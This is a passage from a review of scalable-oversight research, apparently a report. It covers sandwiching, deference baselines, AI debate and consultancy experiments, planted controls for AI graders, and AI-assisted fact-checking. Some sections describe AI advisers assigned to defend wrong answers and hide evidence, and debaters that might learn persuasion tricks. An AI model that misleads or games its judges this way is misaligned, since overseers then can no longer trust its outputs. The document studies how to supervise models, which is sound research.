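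At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments. This is a useful sign that people take the comments seriously, but it doesn't measure how many were correct, since a programmer can follow bad advice or ignore good advice. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed, but they note that such a test can't show whether any new problems it reports are real. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) gives a false positive rate alongside every catch rate, which is a sensible rule for studies of this kind.

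### Planted answers as a check on AI graders

Researchers can plant whole answers as well as bugs. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, tested small language models that give first-aid advice, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 as graders. Each grader scored 287 real answers from 0 to 5 and separately looked for 12 kinds of dangerous instruction. Salvi and colleagues hid 45 control answers among the real ones:

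| Control answer | Number | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer, word for word | 13 | 4–5 |
| Advice only to call the emergency services | 13 | 0–2 |
| Fluent but unhelpful advice | 13 | 0–3 |
| An answer with a planted dangerous instruction | 6 | 0–1 |

Including good answers prevents a grader from passing by giving everything a low score. All four graders scored every control within the expected range and caught all six planted dangers. On the real answers, any two graders gave identical scores only 53% to 64% of the time, but were within one point of each other 92% to 98% of the time.

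The controls were probably much easier to grade than the real answers. Thirteen were exact copies of the reference answer, which the graders could see. The six planted dangers broke rules that the graders had been told to check, and covered only 5 of the 12 kinds. With only six, a grader that misses 39% of such dangers would still catch them all about 5% of the time.

Salvi and colleagues also report that at least one grader flagged dangerous instructions in 80 of the 287 real answers, but all four graders flagged only 31. On the other 49, either some graders missed a danger or others raised a false alarm, and we can't tell which from the perfect scores on the controls.

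## Non-experts assisted by a chatbot on questions with known answers

CriticGPT assisted experienced programmers, who could run the code and judge each of its criticisms. Many graders know less about the subject than the model does and can do little more than ask it further questions. AI researchers call the problem of supervising such a model scalable oversight. To study it, they need questions that experts can answer but the graders can't.

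In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who then mark the results. For example, people with no medical training might question a chatbot about drug interactions, and a pharmacist would then mark the advice they settled on.

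Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, using answer keys in place of the experts. The task is close to grading because picking an option in effect accepts or rejects the model's answer.

### People alone, the model alone and both together

The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. On QuALITY, people had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, but the model received the full text. For each test, four people chatted about 100 questions with an assistant from the AI company Anthropic, then answered another 100 on their own.

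| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

One person with the model scored about 10 points above the model's best result, which is complementarity by a wide margin. The participants thought their questioning had helped. On MMLU, they asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

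But the experiment had only four people and 100 questions, so the margin of error on an assisted score is at least 4 points either way, and about 8 if the four tended to miss the same questions. Bowman and colleagues had hired five people per test but excluded the best one from each, who scored 84% and 89% without help. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, so there was a reason to exclude them, but doing so removed the people the model was least likely to help.

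Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn how far to trust the model. Graders in real use don't get this feedback. The feedback may not have mattered much, because accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Even with it, when the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

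### Questions that people could not answer themselves

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran a similar test on subjects few people know anything about. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one per subject: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave a first answer, chatted with a model, then gave a final answer. They had no web access, but the instructions included the questioning techniques Bowman's participants had recommended.

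The researchers selected the questions so that the model, when asked directly beforehand, was right on exactly three of each person's four. They told participants only that it was right most of the time. (The method section names the model as GPT-3.5, though the paper's introduction to the study mentions GPT-4.)

Non-experts' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

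The model's original answer was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and people got 72 of those right. To reach 71% overall, they must have got about 473 of the other 576 right. Compared with the model, they therefore gained 72 correct answers and lost about 103, a net loss of about 31, or 4% of the total.

In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model itself had switched to the right answer, so these were not corrections. In 40, people had noticed that the model contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Some of the 103 losses may also have occurred because the model gave a worse answer in the chat than it had given beforehand.

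Participants' own hunches probably lowered their accuracy too. Before the chat, those who said they were doing more than guessing were right only 60% of the time. Someone with that accuracy should defer to a source that is right 75% of the time, unless they have found a specific mistake.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat, to encourage them to consider that the model might be wrong. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement from first to final answer was not significantly larger. They were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Such a benefit is hard to detect in the overall score because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 16-point improvement on those questions adds 4 points overall.

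### Online research and confirmation bias

The second study gave people more time and a way to check the model's claims. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on the same subjects, with surgery as the medical topic. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated the probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and updated the probability a final time. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

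The guidance made no significant difference. People who received it scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help a non-expert.

One item had two possible Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed in only one word, *klaku* (weep) or *krixa* (cry out). Two of GPT-4's six suggestions were to check phrases that appeared in both options, which could not help anyone choose between them.

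Checking such details can still make an answer look more credible. A person who believes that the model is right 75% of the time starts with odds of 3 to 1 in its favour. New evidence should change the odds as follows:

New odds = old odds × P(evidence if the answer is right) / P(evidence if the answer is wrong)

If GPT-4 translates "at the funeral" correctly whichever option it picks, the ratio is 1, and confirming the translation should leave the odds at 3 to 1. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and give it too much weight. Someone with this bias might count the correct translation as evidence for GPT-4's choice and become more confident.

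Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues conclude that seeing the answer first had biased the research. Another possibility is that websites also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong. Separating the two explanations would require randomly assigning some people to do the research without seeing GPT-4's answer.

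A small extra group of ten people used only web search and averaged 73%, about the same as those who saw GPT-4's answer. The researchers did not assign them at random, and with so few people the true average could easily be 8 points higher or lower. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study.

Combining web research (73% accuracy) with GPT-4's answers (75%) unsurprisingly gave 74%. When two sources disagree on a question with two options, people have to choose one, and always choosing the better source only matches that source's accuracy. To do better, they need some sign of which source is right on each question.

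### How deferring when unsure can beat both parties

People often know whether they know something, which may explain the earlier success on MMLU. They could have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

Recchia and colleagues looked for evidence of this rule in Bowman's data. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. The difference was larger in a second data set from the same researchers (3.6 and 5.8). If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, correct answers might have followed longer conversations. But this evidence is weak, because hard questions can cause both long conversations and wrong answers. On QuALITY, message counts were almost identical for right and wrong answers.

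A small example shows how far the rule could go. Suppose that a person answers 100 questions with four options each. They know 43 of the answers and guess the other 57, getting 14 of those right by luck:

| Correct answers | Questions the person knows (43) | Questions the person doesn't know (57) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 43 | 14 | 57 |
| Model alone | 24 | 33 | 57 |
| Person who defers when unsure | 43 | 33 | 76 |

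With the model's help, the person scores 19 points higher than either would alone, without detecting any of the model's errors. They answer the 43 questions they know without consulting it and accept its answers to the other 57, including the 24 that are wrong.

The starting scores match the scores of the people and the simply prompted model on MMLU, and the result of 76% is almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. Deference could therefore account for the entire gain, but this doesn't prove that it did, because the example assumes that the model does about equally well on both kinds of question. Questions that are easy for people are often easy for models too. If the model got 33 of the 43 right and 24 of the 57, it would still score 57, but the rule would reach only 67. Participants would then have needed some skill at questioning the model to reach 75%.

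For QuALITY, the same calculation gives about 72%, compared with an observed 77%. The difference is within the margin of error, but people plausibly did some real checking, because they could look up the model's quotations in the story.

### Deference as a baseline

Simple deference means accepting the model's answer every time, so it is as accurate as the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues argue that methods for supervising models should have to beat this baseline.

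A stricter baseline also accounts for what people already know. Researchers can keep a person's first answer when the person was confident and use the model's answer otherwise. This gives the accuracy people would have reached by deferring to the model whenever they were unsure. Any accuracy beyond that suggests that people learned something from the model's explanations or caught some of its errors. The calculation requires an answer given before the person saw the model's, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams, records one for this reason.

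Graders need to do better than simple deference, because deference is useless for supervising a model. A grader who always accepts the model's answer has a false positive rate of 100%, so their grades can't show an organisation whether the model is trustworthy. Recchia and colleagues add that graders may defer even without being shown an answer, because they can often guess what the model's answer would be. For example, someone checking whether a capable model is safe might start out assuming that it is.

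One reply is that combining deference to the model with human knowledge is still a gain, because someone who needs correct answers has no reason to care whether they came from clever questioning or from knowing when not to use the model. People still have knowledge that models lack. For example, Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people were more accurate than an AI fact-checker on the items where its confidence was lower.

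This reply may not hold for better models. When people defer to the model only on questions they can't answer, their gain over the model is the number of questions that they get right and the model gets wrong. In the example, people knew the answers to 43 questions and the model got 24 of those right, so the gain was 19. If a better model got 41 of the 43 right, the gain would fall to 2, however many mistakes it still made on the other 57. People would defer to the model on those 57, so they would catch no errors where they most need to.

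### Results with newer models

The models in these studies are old, and people can add less to what newer models do alone. In more recent trials, people still do better with AI assistance than without it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked court filings for rulings against defendants who had not responded. They were faster and 5.3 points more accurate with an AI assistant.

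Gains over the AI alone are harder to find. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which human-AI combinations were on average less accurate than the better of the two alone. Combinations typically did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people, and did better than either alone where people were better than the AI.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) repeated the MMLU comparison on a much larger scale, with 396 questions and 650 online workers in the main study. On mathematics questions, people assisted by GPT-4o did better than unaided people but worse than GPT-4o alone. Across all subjects, assisted people were less accurate than GPT-4o alone on 57% of the questions and more accurate on 15%. People assisted by Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, were less accurate than that model alone on 39% and more accurate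 on 44%. This fits the idea that people add less as models improve.

Some participants answered each question alone before using the model. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, assistance raises accuracy for anyone whose accuracy alone is below about 84%.

Chang and colleagues also examined why people did worse than the model. They looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest it had given a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a different question or left out information. (GPT-4o itself classified the conversations, so the percentages may be somewhat off.) Most of these errors therefore arose before the person had a correct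 answer to accept or reject, and better judgment about when to trust the model would not have prevented them. An interface that passes the full question to the model might prevent such errors. Recchia's first study had a button that did this, but its participants still did worse than the model, so poor prompting can't be the whole explanation.

The same gap appeared in a study that gave novices more time and stronger models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the others had only the internet. The novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert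 comparison. The models alone still often scored higher than the novices who used them. The study had only 57 participants, 10 of whom did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 6.9 times).

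## Debate: judges who cannot read the source text

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question, and a grader, called the judge, decides which answer is right. Each system can point out the other's mistakes, whereas someone questioning a single chatbot has to find them alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. It relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the debater with the true answer would usually have the advantage.

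### Hiding the text but keeping the answer key

To test debate, researchers need a judge who can't answer the question alone and an answer key to check the judge's answer. Most have used QuALITY, the reading test from the earlier experiments. Usually, the debaters read the whole story, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they select. Software marks the genuine quotations, so a debater can choose a misleading passage but can't pass off an invented one.

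The stories are fiction, so general knowledge is of little use to the judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges for a probability before each debate, and 91% of those probabilities were between 45% and 55%. The experimenters can still mark every verdict against QuALITY's answer key, which is a held-out criterion because the debaters had no part in making it and the judge doesn't see it before deciding.

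The researchers also kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered the same way. Even then, the debaters rated 10% of the answer key's correct answers as arguable and 3% as wrong. Michael and colleagues therefore estimate that a perfect judge would match the key about 92.5% of the time.

### Early studies found no benefit

The first experiments limited judges' access to the story instead of removing it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to pick supporting quotations. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question. On the largest group of questions, workers scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and the quotations, and 71.7% when they also had the arguments. On other questions too, the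 quotations helped but the arguments added nothing.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they could not rebut them. A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), added counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges five minutes per judgment. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

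Both studies used a demanding comparison, because the people who saw no arguments still saw the quotations. The incremental validity of the arguments over the quotations was about zero. Later studies found large gains, but their main comparisons did not include a group that saw only the quotations, so some of those gains may come from the debaters' choice of passages rather than their arguments.

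### Later studies found large gains

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges and used skilled debaters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which the judge talks to one adviser who has read the story. They assign the adviser an answer to defend, which is correct half the time. The adviser may write twice as much per round as a single debater, so the judge gets about the same amount of text as in a debate.

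Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the comparison with AI debaters and both human and AI judges. They also measured how well judges did with only the question and the two answers:

| Judge | Debaters or adviser | Study | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Michael and colleagues | not tested | 74% | 84% |
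| People | GPT-4 | Michael and colleagues | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| People | GPT-4-Turbo | Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | GPT-4-Turbo | Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 10-point gain in the top row comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, so the true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to 20 points. The consultancies also began months after the debates, and some of the participants had changed by then.

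GPT-4 is bad at lying, which may explain why debate didn't help in the second row. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the judges' errors with human advisers, the adviser hid key evidence and the judge failed to draw it out. In a debate, the opposing debater would have had a strong reason to quote that evidence.

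Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, for instance by generating 16 drafts of each argument and having another model choose the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. This is probably the best evidence for debate in these studies, since it suggests that supervision could improve as models become better at arguing. However, choosing among drafts optimizes only mildly for persuasiveness, and developers had already trained these models to be honest. A model trained only to win might find tricks that these debaters did not.

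### An adviser who is wrong half the time

A judge's accuracy in consultancy depends heavily on how often the adviser defends the right answer. Let c be that share, a the judge's accuracy when the adviser is right, and b the judge's accuracy when the adviser is wrong:

Accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × b

A judge who always follows the adviser has an a of 1 and a b of 0, so their accuracy is c. If the experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, this judge scores 50%. If the adviser is a model that defends the answer it believes, and the model is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores 75%. The judge shows no skill in either case, but 70% accuracy in a debate would look like a 20-point gain over the first score and a 5-point loss from the second.

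The effect also appears with real judges. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with the help of GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. In consultancy, where the adviser was right about half the time, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The published breakdown shows that judges in consultancy were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. Putting these rates into the formula gives the accuracy to expect with a better adviser:

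| Share of right advice | Judge who always follows | Judges with the observed rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% |

Consultancy would match debate's 70.1% once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. This assumes judges would treat a more reliable adviser the same way, which is doubtful. They might trust it more and so accept more of its errors. Those errors might also be harder to spot, because a question that misleads a capable model is probably harder than average.

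Michael and colleagues had good reasons for assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is meant to represent a worst case of preference training, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones and the model learns to sound right. An even split also gives researchers as many cases of bad advice as good, and the bad advice matters most for supervision. But in ordinary use, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, people often decide whether to accept one model's answer, and a capable model will be right far more than half the time. Showing that debate works better than a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time therefore doesn't show that it would improve on ordinary use.

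### An adviser who chooses the answer

In open consultancy, the adviser defends the answer it believes. A judge who always follows the adviser therefore matches the AI-alone baseline, which Recchia and colleagues found hard for non-experts to beat.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with both kinds of consultancy on nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four AI models, most of them weaker, judged. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks when the experimenters assigned the adviser's answer.

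To study open consultancy, the researchers selected the conversations in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini gave when asked directly. Gemini chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. The researchers compared this with open debate, in which one debater defends Gemini's choice and the other opposes it. On questions with a hidden text, judges were now more accurate in consultancy than in debate. On the other questions, the best debate judge was about as accurate in debate as in consultancy, and weaker judges were less accurate in debate.

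However, judges in open consultancy tended to agree with the adviser whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also some right ones. Someone who only wants as many right answers as possible from a good model might therefore prefer open consultancy. There is more reason to prefer debate when training the model or checking whether it can be trusted, because the model may learn to repeat errors that judges approve.

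Another comparison, double consultancy, gives the judge a separate argument for each answer but no rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used it to study the effects of training. In a one-turn version, debate and double consultancy both give the judge two independently written arguments. Judges were equally accurate in both before the models were trained. By halfway through training, models trained to win debates produced more useful arguments than models trained as consultants. Competition may therefore improve arguments even when debaters can't answer each other.

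### Judges who lack skill instead of access

A judge who can't read a story can usually understand a passage from it as well as the debaters can, so quoting the decisive sentence closes most of the gap in knowledge. In a dispute over a mathematical proof, however, the judge may have every line and still be unable to tell which one is wrong.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their judges lacked only access to the source text. They also expect debate to work less well without verified quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right. A model's own knowledge often cannot be verified by quotation.

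When judges lack the text rather than the skill to judge it, researchers can also show them the text and compare the results with debate. Khan's AI judges scored 92.5% with the full story, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that even weak judges did best when they read the text themselves, so when judges can do so, debate can at most save time.

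When the judges in Kenton's study already had all the information, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* summarises the early research as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know more than the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found gains from debate even when the judge could see the whole problem. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Neither the solver nor the critic had to argue against its own assessment. Compared with open consultancy, adding the critic raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no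 difference in the other two pairings.

The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A judge who copied a better critic would also improve, although Elasky and colleagues report that the judges who benefited checked the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique worked as well as a full exchange of rebuttals. The rebuttals can therefore be dropped to save effort, but this result weakens the case for debate itself.

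### People judging debates without a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent human experiment, which tested 507 people who lacked knowledge of the subject. They judged statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned an adviser, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser, and had no document to quote from. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

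In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, where the adviser defended each answer equally often, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's low starting point exaggerates its gain, since random guessing after the debate would have raised accuracy to 50%. The published percentages imply a group of about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

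Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before a group discussion. Across all three groups, about 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than guessing. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain because the consultancy group had only about 80 people.

Even 59% accuracy is far below what AI models scored alone. When Carro and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 to choose between the same statements without a debate, each was right about 85% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time. People would have been much more accurate if they had copied any of these models instead of reading debates, but copying a model does not check whether it is honest. Judges who are wrong 41% of the time would also be weak supervisors.

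Debate did not reliably help AI judges either. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. People in Khan's experiment, who could rely on verified quotations from a story, reached 88%. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference in results to the quotations, but that difference is a reason not to expect 88% from graders who cannot check anything.

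## Google DeepMind's fact-checking trials: which kind of assistance helps

A grader with web access and enough time can check most factual claims. Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that does the searching, then tested which parts of its output improve people's verdicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues also tried having the AI grade the sentences it is confident about and people grade the rest.

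In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) describes the setup as a form of sandwiching, with the AI between ordinary graders and expert fact-checkers.

### The answer key and the AI fact-checker

The trials used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might state that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three people with training in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the answer key. The researchers dropped any sentence that one of the three thought needed no checking.

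The graders came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. The researchers selected them for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking, and let them search the web. Graders could also call a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", both of which counted as rating it inaccurate. If a grader said they couldn't assess a sentence confidently, the researchers marked that answer wrong.

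The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from demonstrations written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims. A sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C claims that they contain the vitamin and that the amount is a large part of what people need.
2. It searches the web for support and for contradictions.
3. It selects quotations, which software checks word for word against the search results.
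4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim. For example, adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, and 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

### Sending low-confidence sentences to people

The AI fact-checker runs 50 times on each sentence. About 33 of the runs have a valid format, and their majority verdict becomes the AI's grade. The researchers measure its confidence by how often the runs agree:

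Confidence = valid runs that give the majority verdict / all valid runs

If the AI rates a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 runs, the confidence is 0.61, and if it does so in 30, the confidence is 0.91. The AI's grade stands if its confidence is above 0.62. Otherwise, the majority vote of several people replaces it. This rule sends 280 sentences, or 15% of the total, to people.

The table shows the resulting number of correct grades, calculated from the published percentages:

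| Who grades the low-confidence sentences | High confidence (1,638) | Low confidence (280) | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,513 (92.4%) | 169 (60.5%) | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| Unassisted people | 1,513 (92.4%) | 200 (71.3%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| People who saw the AI's evidence | 1,513 (92.4%) | 237 (84.5%) | 1,750 (91.2%) |

(The published total in the last row is 91.3%. Rounding probably explains the difference.)

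The gain from routing depends on how many sentences go to people and how much better they are than the AI on those sentences:

Gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

For unassisted people, the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 points. This is small but statistically significant, and it shows complementarity: the combination beat both the AI alone and unassisted people alone, who reached only 80.6% on the whole set even by majority vote. Routing worked because people had less trouble with the sentences that were hard for the AI. On those sentences, the AI's accuracy was 27 points below its overall level, while people's was only 9 points below theirs.

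The rule also limits overall accuracy to 93.5%, even if people grade all 280 sentences correctly, because the AI was wrong on about 125 of the sentences it was confident about. Those are more than half of its 236 errors, and no person checks them. They may be the most important errors to find for an organisation that wants to know whether it can trust the AI.

### Nine kinds of assistance

In a second round, the researchers compared unassisted graders with nine groups that each saw a different version of the AI's output. One version showed only the search results, and another added the selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence. Six showed various combinations of evidence with reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score. The ninth, called "debate," showed two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. All nine versions included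 a warning that the information could be misleading.

The table gives the average accuracy of individual graders on the 280 low-confidence sentences. It is lower than the accuracy of a majority vote. Figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from other published results:

| What graders saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right (169) | AI's verdict wrong (111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
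| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

Search results with evidence were the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped graders more when the AI was right but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. Compared with no assistance, an average grader shown all of this would gain about 25 correct grades on the 169 sentences the AI got right and lose about 18 on the 111 it got wrong. The overall rise of 2.5 percentage points hides this over-reliance.

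Graders who saw only the verdict and the confidence score also did significantly worse than unassisted graders when the AI was wrong. Graders who saw the verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, were less accurate in these cases too, but not significantly. At least one of these results narrowly missed the cutoff for significance, so the trial doesn't establish that a verdict is harmful only when shown with a confidence score.

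Evidence may have helped because graders still had to reach their own conclusion. Jain and colleagues point out that the quotations can also be sound when the verdict is wrong, for instance if the AI misreads a good source. The right-hand column therefore doesn't show what happens when the evidence is bad.

Under-reliance is harder to measure in this design. When the AI was right, graders who saw its reasoning and verdict got 14% of the sentences wrong, so they sometimes rejected good advice. Graders who saw only the evidence got 21% of those sentences wrong, but they weren't rejecting the AI's verdict, because they hadn't seen it. They may have misread the quotations, or the quotations may not have settled the question.

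Debate neither helped nor caused significant over-reliance. The version tested was weak, since the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides. It also gave graders twice as much text as the next longest type of assistance, so many may have stopped reading. The graders could also look things up themselves, unlike the judges who had gained most from debate in earlier studies.

Every kind of assistance made graders slower. Search results on their own took the most time, although they barely improved accuracy.

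### Why showing the verdict rarely pays

The low-confidence sentences are a hard test for an assistant that shows its verdict, because the verdict is wrong on 40% of them. The accuracy rates for the two halves allow a rough estimate of what would happen with more reliable verdicts. If graders kept the same rates, their overall accuracy would be:

| Share of AI verdicts that are right | No assistance | Evidence | Evidence, reasoning and verdict | AI alone |
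|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.5% | 67% | 73% | 70% | 60.5% |
| 75% | 69% | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| 90% | 70% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

Showing people the AI's verdict is the most accurate option only when the AI is right about 74% to 76% of the time. Below that range, showing them evidence is more accurate, and above it, using the AI's verdict without involving a person is more accurate.

These are estimates for individual graders, and people would probably do better on sentences that are easier for the AI. Still, the researchers observed a similar result when some fuller versions of the assistant helped more than evidence at higher confidence levels. Using them at those levels did not improve the combined system, probably because the AI alone was more accurate.

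### Does a verdict do more harm than an explanation?

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in a similar task. 208 online workers had to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict with a certainty score and could open two source documents. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty.

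Participants rated the documents as the most useful source whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when they had an explanation. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation.

This is consistent with the Google DeepMind result, because Warren and colleagues' group without explanations still saw the verdict and the certainty score. Google DeepMind's graders over-relied on that combination even without seeing the AI's reasoning. An explanation may do little further harm once people know what the AI concluded. Warren and colleagues had no group that worked without the verdict, so their experiment can't show whether seeing the verdict lowered accuracy.

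### Is the benefit of evidence real?

Evidence raised individual accuracy by 6 points, with a p-value of 0.023. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if evidence had no real effect. But the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with the unassisted group. If none of them had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would reach this p-value is:

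1 − (1 − 0.023)⁹ = 0.19

A simple correction for nine comparisons lowers the usual significance cutoff from 0.05 to 0.0056, and the result does not meet it. Evidence also did significantly better than only two of the other kinds of assistance, debate and the verdict with a confidence score.

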